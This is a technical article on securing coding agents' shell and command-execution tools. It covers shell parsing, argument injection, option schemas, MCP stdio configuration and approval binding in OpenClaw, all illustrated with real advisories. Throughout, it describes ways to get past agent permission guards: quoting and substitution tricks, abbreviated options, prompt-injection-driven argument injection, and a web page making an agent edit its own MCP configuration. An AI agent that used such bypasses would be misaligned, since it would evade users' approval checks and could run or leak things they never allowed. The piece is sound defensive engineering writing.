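1. **Expansion.** The shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory, `$NAME` with a variable's value, `$(command)` with that command's output, and `$((2+3))` with 5.
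2. **Field splitting.** It splits the results of unquoted expansions, normally at spaces, tabs and newlines.
3. **File-name patterns.** It replaces an unquoted pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
4. **Quote removal.** It deletes the quote characters that were in the original line.

According to the *Shell Expansions* chapter of GNU's Bash manual, Bash follows the same order but starts with brace expansion, which turns `{a,b}.txt` into two words.

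Suppose the variable `WHO` contains `Ana *.txt`, the working directory contains `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`, and the agent asks for this command:

```
echo "Report for" $WHO
```

| After this step | First word | Second word | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the line | `echo` | `"Report for"` | `$WHO` |
| Expansion | `echo` | `"Report for"` | `Ana *.txt` (one word) |
| Field splitting | `echo` | `"Report for"` | `Ana` and `*.txt` |
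| File-name patterns | `echo` | `"Report for"` | `Ana`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt` |
| Quote removal | `echo` | `Report for` | `Ana`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt` |

The argument vector is then:

```
["echo", "Report for", "Ana", "notes.txt", "plan.txt"]
```

Bash has its own built-in `echo`, but a separate program would receive the same list. The two file names in it come from neither the line nor the variable. Small changes elsewhere give a different list:

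| Change | Arguments after `Report for` |
|---|---|
| Someone deletes `plan.txt` | `Ana` and `notes.txt` |
| `WHO` has no value | None |
| The line contains `"$WHO"` instead of `$WHO` | `Ana *.txt`, as one argument |
| zsh runs the line instead of bash | `Ana *.txt`, as one argument |

The last row matters because zsh is the default shell on Macs. By default, zsh doesn't split the value of an unquoted variable, so a guard that reproduced bash's rules perfectly would still predict the wrong arguments in that case.

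The shell also does things that don't appear in the argument vector. In `echo hello > notes.txt`, `echo` receives only `hello`, but the shell has already emptied the file. The first word may also not refer to a program file. A shell looks for a function of that name before it searches PATH, so if an earlier line defined a function called `git`, `git status` calls that function.

Command substitution is the hardest step for a guard, because the shell has to run the inner command to get the text it puts in the line. The guard can't get that text without running the command first, and the shell's later run may give a different result. A variable can also determine whether the inner command runs at all. In the POSIX standard's example `${x:-$(ls)}`, the shell runs `ls` only if `x` is empty or unset.

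The shell finds operators before it expands variables, which gives some protection. If `WHO` contains a semicolon, `echo $WHO` just prints it. But this protection disappears if the text goes through two shells. In `bash -c "echo $WHO"`, the outer shell inserts the value and the inner shell parses the resulting line, so the semicolon ends the `echo` command and the text after it runs as another command.

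### What a pattern can't match

A shell uses both the text of a command and the current state, including variables, functions and the files in the working directory, to determine which programs run and with what arguments. Whether the command is safe depends on those programs and arguments, but a pattern matched against the raw text tests only the text.

Different command texts can produce the same arguments. `echo hello` and `"echo" hello` both produce `["echo", "hello"]`, because the shell removes the quotes. Each letter of a program's name can be bare or inside its own quotes, so a name of n letters has at least 2^n spellings, or 16 for `echo`. A deny rule that checks the text has to match all of them, and it still won't match a name that comes from a variable.

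Allow rules fail by accepting commands they were not meant to allow. A rule that accepts any line beginning with `ls` also accepts a line that lists a directory and then runs another program. If the rule covers the whole line but permits variables, the same approved text can later run with different arguments.

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents, found that ten left the boundary between agent and shell open to attack in at least one documented configuration. Well-funded products have had similar faults. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) records that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made errors in parsing shell commands that let attackers bypass its read-only check until version 1.0.93.

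Parsing a command first doesn't help if the guard then converts the result back to text and checks that. The code editor Zed made this mistake in its agent's permission system. It parsed each command into the correct words, but then rebuilt a string with the original quotes and compared that string with its patterns. Feldman explains in *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system* that a built-in deny rule therefore missed quoted versions of a command it was meant to block.

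### Start the program without a shell

The simplest repair is to give the operating system a program and a list of arguments. Suppose the tool has a branch name in the variable `branch` and wants to show that branch's history:

| Language | Without a shell | With a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `subprocess.run(["git", "log", branch])` | `subprocess.run("git log " + branch, shell=True)` |
| Node.js | `execFile("git", ["log", branch])` | `exec("git log " + branch)` |
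| Go | `exec.Command("git", "log", branch)` | `exec.Command("sh", "-c", "git log "+branch)` |

In the middle column, `branch` stays one argument even if it contains spaces, semicolons or dollar signs. In the right-hand column, a shell parses the contents of `branch` along with the rest of the line.

Python and Node each have an option that runs a command through a shell even when the program passes a list. Node's `execFile` with `shell: true` joins the strings into one line without quoting them. With `shell=True`, Python on Unix treats the first string as the whole command and gives the rest to the shell as the shell's own arguments, so `["git", "log"]` runs `git` alone. Go has no such option, so a programmer who wants a shell has to name it, which makes the unsafe call easier to find in a code review.

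Programmers often keep the shell and escape the untrusted value instead. GitHub's *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input*, a guide for its code scanner CodeQL, recommends `execFile` for a simple download. A program can also count the lines in the download without a shell. It can start the download and the line counter itself and connect the output of one to the input of the other, or it can count the lines in JavaScript. But for a command that pipes the download into a line counter, the guide says that `execFile` won't work because a shell has to interpret the pipe, and recommends escaping the path with the shell-quote library.

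Escaping has another problem in an agent. In GitHub's example, the programmer wrote the command and only the path is untrusted. An agent's model writes the whole line, so there is no trusted part to insert an escaped value into. The tool call itself should have the right structure:

```
{ "name": "run_program",
  "arguments": { "program": "git",
                 "args": ["log", "--oneline"],
                 "directory": "/work/project" } }
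```

The guard checks these strings, and the tool passes the same strings to the operating system. If the model writes `$WHO` or `*.txt`, the program receives those characters literally. That breaks some commands that would work in a terminal. Instead of using a wildcard, the model has to list the files and then name the ones it wants. The directory is a separate field because `cd` changes the directory of the shell that runs it, and there is no shell here.

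Passing a command as a list of arguments gives no protection if the program is a shell, as in `["bash", "-c", "..."]`, because the shell runs the last string as a script. A list also doesn't make the program's options safe, since Git and many other tools have options that start other programs.

### Why Windows is different

On Unix-like systems, when one process starts another, the kernel passes the arguments as separate strings. On Windows, the new process receives its command line as one string and splits it into arguments itself. When a Python or Go program supplies a list of arguments on Windows, the library joins them into one string, adding quotes and backslashes so that the receiving program can recover the list.

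This works for most programs because they split their command lines by the rules in Microsoft's C library. A few don't, including `cmd.exe`, the Windows command interpreter, which gives special meaning to characters such as `&` and `%` and treats quotes differently. Windows also starts `cmd.exe` automatically when a program asks it to run a batch file (`.bat` or `.cmd`). A shell can therefore interpret the arguments even when the developer passes them as a list and never asks for a shell.

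In April 2024, the Rust project announced that its standard library didn't escape arguments properly for batch files (CVE-2024-24576). An attacker who controlled an argument could make `cmd.exe` run other commands. Rust 1.77.2 improved the escaping and returned an error for any argument it couldn't escape safely. But the fix missed some batch files because it recognised them by the end of their names. Windows ignores trailing spaces and full stops in a file name, while Rust treated them as part of the name. Rust 1.81 fixed this in September 2024 (CVE-2024-43402).

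Other languages had the same weakness. Node.js now refuses to start a batch file unless the program turns on the `shell` option. This alerts developers to the danger, but they still have to quote the arguments themselves. Python's documentation warns that Windows may run batch files in a shell whatever arguments the program passes to the library.

Coding agents often run batch files on Windows, where the `npm` command is a file called `npm.cmd`. Approving `["npm", "test"]` there does not avoid the shell. The tool should find out which file a command name refers to before running it. If it is a batch file, the tool can start the underlying program directly, which for npm means running `node.exe` with npm's own script as an argument. If the tool runs the batch file instead, it should refuse any argument containing characters outside a short safe list.

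### A small language for pipelines

A coding agent that could run only one program at a time would be awkward to use. Models have read a great many shell commands and write pipelines readily, and some tasks need one program's output to go straight into another. The tool can support this with a grammar small enough to check completely:

```
line      = pipeline, then any number of:  ("&&" or "||" or ";") pipeline
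pipeline  = command, then any number of:  "|" command
command   = one or more words
word      = plain characters,
            or 'text in single quotes',
            or "text in double quotes" without $, ` or \
```

Plain characters are letters, digits and a few marks such as `-`, `.` and `/`. Under POSIX, everything between single quotes is literal, and only the dollar sign, backquote and backslash keep special meanings between double quotes. The guard can therefore work out the value of every word in this grammar from the text alone.

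The guard rejects everything else, including variables, substitutions, file-name patterns, loops and functions. It also rejects redirections, unless the operator adds a rule that checks the file as carefully as a file-writing tool would. Settings placed before a command, as in `PAGER=cat git log`, need their own rule because they change how the program behaves.

The line `git log --oneline | head -n 5` becomes two argument vectors:

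```
["git", "log", "--oneline"]
["head", "-n", "5"]
```

The guard checks both programs. The tool then starts them without a shell and connects the first one's output to the second one's input. For `&&`, the tool waits for the left side to finish and starts the right side only if the left side succeeded. For `||`, it starts the right side only if the left side failed, and for `;` it starts the right side either way.

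Running the parsed command matters more than the quality of the parser. If the parser misreads a quote, the agent runs the misread command, but the guard has checked that same command, so the user gets a puzzling error rather than a security hole. If the tool sends the original line to bash, any difference between how the parser and bash read it could let a command past the guard, as with the URL parsers described earlier. An operator who can't avoid the shell should at least build a new line from the parsed words, each in single quotes, and run that instead of the original.

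### How existing agents handle unknown values

OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a similar grammar to check commands. According to OpenAI, Codex compares a command's argument list with the operator's rules. If the command runs a script in a shell, Codex splits the script into separate commands only when it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex treats any other script as a single call to bash. A rule that permits `git log` won't match that call, which is the safe result. But a general rule permitting `bash -lc` permits every script that Codex can't split.

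Zed became stricter after the quoting fault. It used to check the commands it found inside a substitution and allow the line if its rules permitted all of them. That was unsafe even with a perfect parser, because the inner command's output becomes part of the outer command, and that output doesn't exist yet when Zed checks the line. Feldman's *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands* describes a later change that makes Zed refuse variables and substitutions before it opens a terminal. Zed now also refuses lines that its parser can't read, which it used to send to a person for approval.

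Zed returns an error message with instructions for the model to work out the values itself and try again, or to ask the user for them. This is better than asking a person to approve `echo $WHO`, who usually doesn't know what `WHO` contains either. On the second attempt, the line contains the actual value, so the guard can check it. Zed doesn't refuse such commands if the user has allowed all terminal commands and set no rules restricting them, though its built-in deny rules still apply.

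Salesforce's Agentforce coding tool always asks for approval when double-quoted text contains a variable in `${...}` or a command substitution. Its documentation describes both as running code. A plain variable doesn't run anything by itself, but asking is still reasonable because the approved text doesn't determine which arguments the command will receive.

These parsers still have to interpret a command the same way the shell does. Zed runs the command in the user's own shell, according to a comment in *terminal_tool.rs*, the source file for its terminal tool. Zed's *Tool Permissions* lists more than a dozen supported shells, including zsh, fish, PowerShell and `cmd`, whose grammars differ widely. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a known mismatch between parser and shell. Tyriar, one of its developers, wrote that it would parse zsh commands with a bash grammar because no zsh grammar was available,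 so it would miss commands inside zsh-only constructs. VS Code labels its automatic approval "best effort".

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* defines an even simpler recogniser, which extracts program names from a line so that the software behind GitHub Copilot can decide whether to allow the line. The specification excludes full POSIX parsing. A partial parser is fine if the guard refuses everything the parser can't parse, but it's dangerous if the parser returns the names it found and the guard treats them as the complete list.

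### Continue's five stages

Continue is an open-source coding assistant that runs inside an editor or from the command line. It is the one agent whose guard Adversa AI recommends as a model. The guard gives each command one of three verdicts: run it, ask a person, or block it whatever the user's settings. Adversa AI describes five stages:

1. The shell-quote library divides the line into words and removes the quotes.
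2. If a word contains a variable or is empty, the guard asks a person.
3. The guard extracts the command inside any substitution and checks it in the same way. The whole line can't get a more permissive verdict than the inner command.
4. If a pipe leads into a shell or a language interpreter such as Python, the guard asks a person, because it can't know what code will arrive.
5. The guard blocks commands on a fixed list of destructive ones.

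Adversa AI gave the guard 21 commands designed to get past checks of this kind, and the guard allowed none of them to run without a person's approval. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence about commands outside the test. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, zero failures would be consistent at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to 13%, because 0.87^21 is about 0.05. The commands came from known types of bypass, and an attacker can look for new ones.

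At the third stage, a guard can work out what an `echo` of fixed words will print, but parsing can't determine what a command that reads a file will print. Adversa AI also reports that the guard misses some substitutions inside quoted arguments and recognises only some of the options that make an ordinary program destructive. Adversa AI still calls the design sound, which is too generous for a guard with a known way to bypass it. A grammar that refused every substitution wouldn't miss the ones inside quoted arguments.

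Developers also have to answer extra questions because of this caution. Harmless uses of `$HOME` trigger the second stage, and creating a folder named after the current month triggers the third. Some of these questions come from parsing faults. pragnyanramtha (2026), an outside contributor, points out in the proposal *Fix terminal command substitution quote handling* that Continue asks about substitutions inside single quotes, where the shell treats them as plain text. The proposal, which was still open in May, would also make the guard check commands inside process substitutions, a bash feature that presents a command's output as a file.

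Continue's command-line version has an `--auto` mode for running without interruptions, which treats the verdict "ask a person" as permission. When Adversa AI tested 24 harmful commands in the default mode, Continue either stopped each one or asked a person about it. With `--auto`, the guard stopped only the six commands it blocks outright, and the other 18 ran or would have run.

In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-76072 Detail* described how this affects the fifth stage. The shell-quote library replaces a variable with an empty word, so when a deletion command gives its target as a variable, the guard finds no dangerous path in it. The shell then expands the variable to a real directory and deletes that directory. In the editor, the second stage would have detected the empty word and prompted the user. In an unattended run, the only remaining check is the list of blocked commands, which this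 command doesn't match.

The list is also shorter than Adversa AI's account suggests. Adversa AI says the guard protects `/home`, `/var` and `/opt` from recursive deletion, but VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist* reports that it doesn't block deletion of any of them. VulnCheck names the function and the exact paths that function tests, so operators should assume that its narrower list is right. On 21 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-76072* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known exploitation.

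Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the five stages in two days. Getting the quoting and the list right would probably take much longer, judging by Continue's difficulties. The unattended mode is easier to fix. When nobody is there, the guard should treat "ask a person" as a refusal and return an error, so the model can retry with a command that contains no unknown values.

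## Is a permitted program safe with any arguments and settings?

A program can receive exactly the arguments the guard approved and still do something the guard was meant to prevent. Many ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs, and many read settings from environment variables and configuration files. A guard therefore has to control a program's options and settings as well as check its name.

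### When a value becomes an option

Suppose an agent's search tool takes some text from the model and gives it to ripgrep (`rg`), a program that searches files:

```
["rg", text, "src"]
```

The tool doesn't use a shell, so `text` always reaches ripgrep as one argument. But ripgrep, like most command-line programs, treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. If the model passes `--files` as the text to find, ripgrep lists the files in `src` instead of searching them. This is argument injection, in which a program interprets data as an option.

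The search tool ripgrep can list files harmlessly, but it also has an option that runs another program on each file before searching it. In October 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which describes argument injection in three popular agents that it doesn't name. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine.) In each agent, the researchers used a permitted program's options to run code of their choice without the user's approval.

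An MCP server for Git had the same fault. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), two functions in mcp-server-git passed values directly to Git, so a value that looked like an option could make Git overwrite a local file. MITRE's 2025 record classifies the fault as CWE-88, the standard category for argument injection.

### The double-hyphen separator

By convention, the argument `--` marks the end of a program's options, and the program treats everything after it as data. Trail of Bits gives this example of a safe call:

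```
["rg", "-C", "4", "--trim", "--color=never", "--heading",
 "-F", "--", user_input, "."]
```

The developer has fixed every argument before the separator. `-C 4` shows four lines of context before and after each match, and `-F` makes ripgrep search for the exact text instead of treating it as a pattern. If `user_input` is `--files`, ripgrep now searches for those characters.

Some programs don't follow the convention. The Unix program `find` takes a list of starting folders and then a list of tests, and it treats the first argument that begins with a hyphen as the start of the tests, even after a separator. A tool can keep a relative folder name from being read as a test by putting `./` in front of it.

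Git uses the `--` separator differently, to mark what follows as file names, such as `guide` in `git log -- guide`. The separator can't protect a branch name, which has to come before it. Recent versions of Git accept `--end-of-options` for this purpose. The fix to mcp-server-git rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, then checks that the value refers to something in the repository. For read-only commands, the tool could also pass Git the commit identifier from that check instead of the branch name, which can refer to a different commit by the time the command runs.

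A separator also doesn't help when the value is itself a small program. `sed`, which edits text, takes a script as an ordinary argument, and in the GNU version that script can run shell commands. The script is in the right place and doesn't start with a hyphen, so the checking tool has to inspect its contents. Docs.rs' *agcodex-execpolicy 0.1.0*, the code of a published fork of OpenAI's Codex, accepts `sed` scripts only in a few forms its developers consider safe.

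The separator does not restrict options that come before it. If the model may choose those options, the guard has to check them, and a guard that searches for forbidden names can miss abbreviations. For example, GNU `sort` accepts `--rev` for `--reverse`. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that Claude Code blocked a dangerous Git option by its full name but allowed a shortened form.

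### Names, typed tools and schemas

Developers have three main ways to limit what a permitted program can do:

| Design | What the model supplies | What the guard or tool controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of program names | A whole command | The name | The options are unrestricted |
| Typed tool | Values such as a search text and a folder | The complete argument vector | Someone has to write each tool |
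| Option schema | A whole command | The name, each option and each value | Someone has to describe each program |

A list of permitted program names is the easiest check to write and the weakest. Developers often strengthen it by blocking dangerous options, but they have to find them all. Claude Code's earlier guard did this with patterns for commands that usually only read, such as `sort` and `sed`. RyotaK found eight ways past it, three of which used features its developers had overlooked. A new release of a program can also add a dangerous option that the developers haven't blocked.

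In another case, the guard misread options it recognised. It parsed every option of `xargs`, which runs a command on a list of inputs, as taking a value. One of them doesn't, so the guard treated the next word as that option's value, while `xargs` treated it as the program to run. This parser mismatch resembles the ones in URLs, but the shell's rules can't settle it because each program reads its own options. According to RyotaK, Anthropic fixed the faults by replacing the list of forbidden patterns with an allowlist.

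A typed tool gives the model no options to misuse. The model might ask for this search:

```
{ "name": "search_files",
  "arguments": { "text": "--files",
                 "folder": "src",
                 "ignore_case": true } }
```

The tool then builds the arguments itself:

```
["/usr/bin/rg", "--no-config", "--color=never",
 "-F", "-i", "--", "--files", "./src"]
```

The `ignore_case` field can only add `-i` or leave it out. Trail of Bits calls this design a facade and considers it much better than a list of names, though less safe than a sandbox. A typed tool still needs the separator. One of the three agents in the firm's tests had a separate tool for each program, but its search tool put the model's text directly into the argument list, where the program could treat it as an option.

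An option schema suits agents whose models already write commands. The guard parses the command into an argument vector, looks up the program's schema and rejects any option that the schema doesn't list. The Codex fork works this way. According to the code on Docs.rs, its matcher rejects `--` because the developers haven't added support for it. This is safe because the matcher checks arguments that begin with a hyphen against the list of permitted options, but it means the agent can't search for text that starts with a hyphen.

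Codex's current rules are easier to write. Each one matches the beginning of an argument list, so a rule that permits `git log` also permits any options after it. OpenAI documents the command `codex execpolicy check`, which shows the rules that match a given command and the strictest decision among them. Operators should try it with options they want Codex to refuse as well as commands they want to allow.

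### A schema for read-only search

This schema lets the model search a project with ripgrep:

```
program      rg, always run as /usr/bin/rg
always add   --no-config  --color=never
flags        -i  -n  -F  -l
options      -C   a whole number from 0 to 10
             -t   one of: py, js, md
separator    required
arguments    one search text of 1 to 200 characters
             one to five paths inside the project, none hidden
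otherwise    refuse
```

The flags make ripgrep ignore case, show line numbers, search for exact text and list only the names of matching files. `-t` limits the search to one type of file. The guard would decide as follows:

| Command from the model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rg -i -C 2 -- todo src` | Run | Every part matches |
| `rg -i todo src` | Refuse | It has no separator |
| `rg -C 500 -- todo src` | Refuse | The value is too large |
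| `rg -L -- todo src` | Refuse | `-L` follows links, which can lead out of the project |
| `rg -f words.txt -- src` | Refuse | `-f` reads search patterns from a file |
| `rg --ignore-case -- todo src` | Refuse | The schema contains only the short form |
| `rg -- todo ../private` | Refuse | The path is outside the project |

Whoever writes the schema doesn't need to know that ripgrep has an option that starts other programs. The guard refuses any option that isn't in the schema, including this one and any that a later version adds. The guard will also refuse some harmless commands, such as the one with `--ignore-case`. If the error message lists the permitted options, the model can correct the command and try again.

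A short schema is also possible to test completely. Four flags give 2^4 = 16 combinations. `-C` can be absent or have one of 11 values, and `-t` can be absent or have one of three. If each option appears at most once and order doesn't matter, there are

16 × 12 × 4 = 768

combinations, and a test can run all of them. Ripgrep has roughly a hundred options, so nobody could do the same for the whole program.

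To apply the path rule, the guard should first resolve the path, including any links, and then compare whole folder names. Comparing only the leading characters would treat `/work/project-old` as part of `/work/project`. Another process could still replace a folder with a link after the check, so a limit on file access enforced from outside the process is also useful.

The schema excludes hidden paths because projects often keep passwords in files such as `.env`. Ripgrep skips hidden files by default but searches them if the command names them. Even a read-only search can reveal a password to the model, and another tool might then send it somewhere.

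### Settings the program inherits

A program can behave differently with the same arguments if its settings change. For example, if the environment variable `RIPGREP_CONFIG_PATH` contains the path of a file, ripgrep adds the options in that file to the ones on the command line. An approved search can therefore gain an option that the guard would have refused, so the schema always adds `--no-config` to turn this feature off.

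It isn't practical to find and disable every such variable in every program. Some affect almost all of them. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` can load extra code into a program as it starts, whatever its arguments. The tool should therefore begin with an empty environment and add only what the program needs:

```
subprocess.run(
    ["/usr/bin/rg", "--no-config", "--color=never",
     "-F", "--", text, "./src"],
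    cwd="/work/project",
    env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LANG": "C.UTF-8"},
    stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
    timeout=10)
```

In Python, the `env` argument replaces the inherited environment. A command's `Env` field does the same in Go, but if the developer leaves it unset, the program inherits everything. An empty environment also avoids passing secrets to the program, since developers often store API keys in environment variables.

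The call gives ripgrep's absolute path, so it doesn't matter which `rg` comes first in PATH. The Codex fork also lists fixed paths because, according to a comment in its code on Docs.rs, `/bin/ls` is harder to compromise than whatever `ls` the user's PATH finds. According to the same comment, the calling software may ignore those paths and use the plain name, which would undo the protection. An absolute path also doesn't help if the agent can write to the folder that holds the program, which is often the case for tools installed inside a project. The short PATH in the call is still necessary because many programs start helpers by name.

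Each command should run in a fresh process. Some agents keep one shell open for a whole session, so a variable or function that one command sets can change what a later command does. For example, before version 2.3 of the code editor Cursor, its agent could change environment variables without approval and so influence trusted commands, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*.

Configuration files in the project still take effect in a clean environment. Git reads `.git/config` in every repository, and that file can name programs for Git to run when it compares files. An ordinary clone doesn't copy this file from the remote server, but a downloaded archive can include one, and an agent with a general file-writing tool can edit it. The guard should refuse writes to `.git` by any tool except Git. For `git diff`, it can also add `--no-ext-diff` and `--no-textconv`, which turn off external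 comparison and conversion programs.

If a program needs a home folder, the tool can give it an empty one so that it doesn't read the user's personal settings. This sometimes breaks a legitimate task. For instance, Git may not find the user's name for a new commit, but the tool can supply that one setting itself.

### Build and test tools run the repository's code

For some programs, restricting options makes little difference because their job is to run code from the project:

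| Command | What it runs |
|---|---|
| `make` | Commands in the project's `Makefile` |
| `npm test` | The test command in `package.json` |
| `pytest` | Test files and any `conftest.py` |
| `go test` | Test functions and the code they call |
| `cargo build` | The build script `build.rs`, if there is one |

The first of Trail of Bits' three agents let the model run unit tests without restriction. The researchers used an option of `go test` that starts the tests through another program. Blocking that option would have stopped their method, but `go test` would still have run any code in the test files.

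Coding agents usually write those files too. If an agent can edit a test and run the tests without approval, it can run any code it can write, even though neither permission looks dangerous by itself. A typed tool called `run_tests` that takes no arguments has the same effect. So does a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, if its configuration file is itself a program, as ESLint's `eslint.config.js` is.

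An operator should therefore treat permission to build or test a project as permission to run any code the project contains. That may be acceptable for a company's own repository, but a stranger's contribution can add a test or change the build script. It is safer to run these tools in a sandbox without credentials or network access. Asking a person to approve each run would be slow because agents need to run tests often, and the person would have to read all the changed code to make a sound decision.

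### A list can be too broad

A guard can recognise every command correctly and still permit too much. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad before version 1.0.4, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. To exploit this reliably, an attacker needed to get untrusted text into the model's context, which is easy when the agent reads web pages and other people's code. The entry lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

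Anthropic's list shows why "read-only" is a poor test for what to permit. A program that looks up host names changes nothing on the machine, but it can leak data through DNS. If the list also includes a program that reads files, the agent can read a file with one program and leak its contents with the other.

Trail of Bits found a similar combination in the second agent it examined. The developers had blocked well-known options for running programs, and the agent asked before creating a file. But two permitted programs had no restrictions on their options. The researchers used one to write a file and the other to run it.

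Operators should therefore review the whole list together. They need to check whether any permitted command can send out what another can read, and whether any can write a file that another will run or use as configuration. Adding a program can change both answers. Trail of Bits also recommends logging every command, and asking a person when a series of tool calls looks suspicious even though the guard would allow each one.

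### Commands that come from configuration

Some commands don't come from a tool call at all. An MCP client can start a tool server on its own machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the text streams that every program has. This arrangement is called the stdio transport. The client's configuration contains the command:

```
{ "command": "python", "args": ["myapp.py"] }
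```

The client runs this command before the model can call any of the server's tools, so a guard on tool calls doesn't check it. Anyone who can change the configuration can choose which program the client runs.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. The SDKs pass the configured command to the operating system without restricting it. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security says it made more than 30 disclosures to software projects and ran commands on six live platforms.

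The platforms and products failed in different ways, as a technical account by OX Security shows:

- **LangFlow**, a framework for building AI applications, let people configure MCP servers without logging in. The researchers found 915 copies of it on the public internet.
- **Letta**, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers in its interface. Its own server still accepted the stdio type if someone edited the request.
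- **Flowise**, another tool for building agents, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. The researchers got past this with an option of `npx`, a permitted program that runs JavaScript packages.
- **Windsurf**, a code editor, let its agent change the MCP configuration file. A malicious web page could make the agent add a server, which the editor then started without asking the user.

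Flowise's list of program names failed for the same reason as the lists in coding agents. OX Security reports a similar fault in Upsonic, an agent framework that also restricted commands by name.

Anthropic disagreed that this was a vulnerability. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic and LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, both called it "expected behavior". Anthropic argued that changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to put responsibility on the developers who use it. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that Microsoft took the same position, and that the main argument was that a general standard shouldn't limit what developers can run.

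According to Model Context Protocol's security policy, a local server already has code execution "by virtue of being run", and the stdio transport isn't a sandbox. When someone installs a program on their own computer and asks the client to start it, the program can do anything that user can do. The client would learn very little by checking that the program's name is `python`, because the danger is in the script it runs, such as `myapp.py`.

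This also weakens one of OX Security's remedies. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with the firm, lists four:

1. Start servers only from a manifest, a fixed description of the server, instead of a free-form command.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Require a "dangerous mode" setting before the library will accept a command that isn't fixed in advance.
4. Have marketplaces require manifests signed by verified developers.

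The second would stop crude attempts, but MCP servers commonly start through Python or `npx`, and a list that includes either one permits almost anything. The third wouldn't stop a developer who turns the setting on to make a product work, but it would make the danger visible in the code, much as Go makes developers name a shell to use one.

OX Security is right that Anthropic's reply doesn't fit several of these cases. Anthropic assumes that the person who approves a command owns the machine that will run it, and only that person's approval can justify running it. On LangFlow and Letta, an outsider supplied a command that ran on someone else's server. In Windsurf, the user had no chance to review the change.

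The firm's estimate of the scale, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, is less convincing. The downloads include copies of the library in programs that only ever start one fixed server. The flaw is exploitable only where someone untrusted can influence the command. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the applications that allowed this, although safer defaults in the SDKs would probably have prevented some of the mistakes.

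The MCP project had already tightened the rules for one common case, clients that can install a local server with one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) says that before running anything, such a client must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. Model Context Protocol guidance adds that clients should highlight suspicious parts of a command, such as `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights. A command like `npx some-package` looks the same whether the package is safe or malicious, and Delimarsky acknowledges that an attacker may make a malicious command look legitimate and that users may still approve one.

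A platform that serves many users can avoid the problem by never accepting a command from them. The operator writes the complete commands in advance:

```
servers = {
  "docs":   ["/opt/mcp/docs-server", "--read-only"],
  "search": ["/opt/mcp/search-server"]
}
```

A user sends only the name `docs`, and the platform refuses any name that isn't in the table. OX Security suggested much the same design to Anthropic. The platform has to enforce this rule on its server, because an interface can hide an option without disabling it, as Letta's did with stdio. Developers need to add servers freely on their own machines, so there the client should ask the user about each new command and prevent the agent's file tools from accessing the client's configuration.

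## How can an approval stay tied to the command that runs?

An agent's tool may run a command minutes after a person approves it, and a standing approval can last for months. In that time, someone can change the files and settings that determine what the command does. The tool therefore has to record exactly what the person approved and refuse to run anything else.

OpenClaw's developers spent much of early 2026 finding out how much that record has to contain. OpenClaw is the agent with the `web_fetch` rebinding fault described earlier. Its central process, the gateway, can send commands to other machines, called nodes. When a command needs approval, OpenClaw gives the agent an identifier for the request and lets it keep working. The request expires after 30 minutes by default.

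Half an hour is far longer than the gaps in the file races that Dean and Hu measured, so an attacker doesn't need precise timing. The agent may make the change itself, because it can usually write to the project it is working on and may be following an injected instruction.

### What OpenClaw's approvals left out

The first fault involved the working directory. Up to version 2026.2.24, the gateway checked the directory's path as text, and the node looked up that path when it later ran the command. The path could be a symbolic link, a name that stands for another path. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026), published on 3 March, someone could point the link at a different directory after the approval. A command such as `sh ./report.sh` would then run the `report.sh` in the new directory. Version 2026.2.25 refused any working directory that was a link.

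That repair missed links higher up in the path. In `/work/current/reports`, for example, `reports` can be an ordinary directory while `current` is a link. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117* (2 March 2026) describes how changing such a link made the command run in a different location while the path in the approval stayed the same. Version 2026.2.26 refuses paths that contain a changeable link in a parent directory. It also introduced a stored plan, in which the node works out the arguments and directory before anyone approves the command. The gateway uses those stored values when it sends the command to run.

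The plan didn't yet specify which program file would run. If a command began with a bare name such as `tr`, a change to PATH after the approval could make the node start a different file, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25128* (2 March 2026). Since version 2026.3.1, the plan has contained the program's full path with all links resolved. This prevents the node from running a different `tr` from an earlier directory in PATH, but it doesn't protect against someone overwriting the file at the approved path.

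The next gap was that an approval did not cover a script's contents. A caller could get approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and have OpenClaw run the new version, since every argument still matched. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), dated 12 March, shows that the repair took two attempts. On 7 March, the developers began recording a snapshot of the script file for shells and a few other interpreters. A review the next day found that scripts for bun and deno, two programs that run JavaScript, still had no snapshot. The developers fixed that on 9 March, and version 2026.3.8 contains the full repair.

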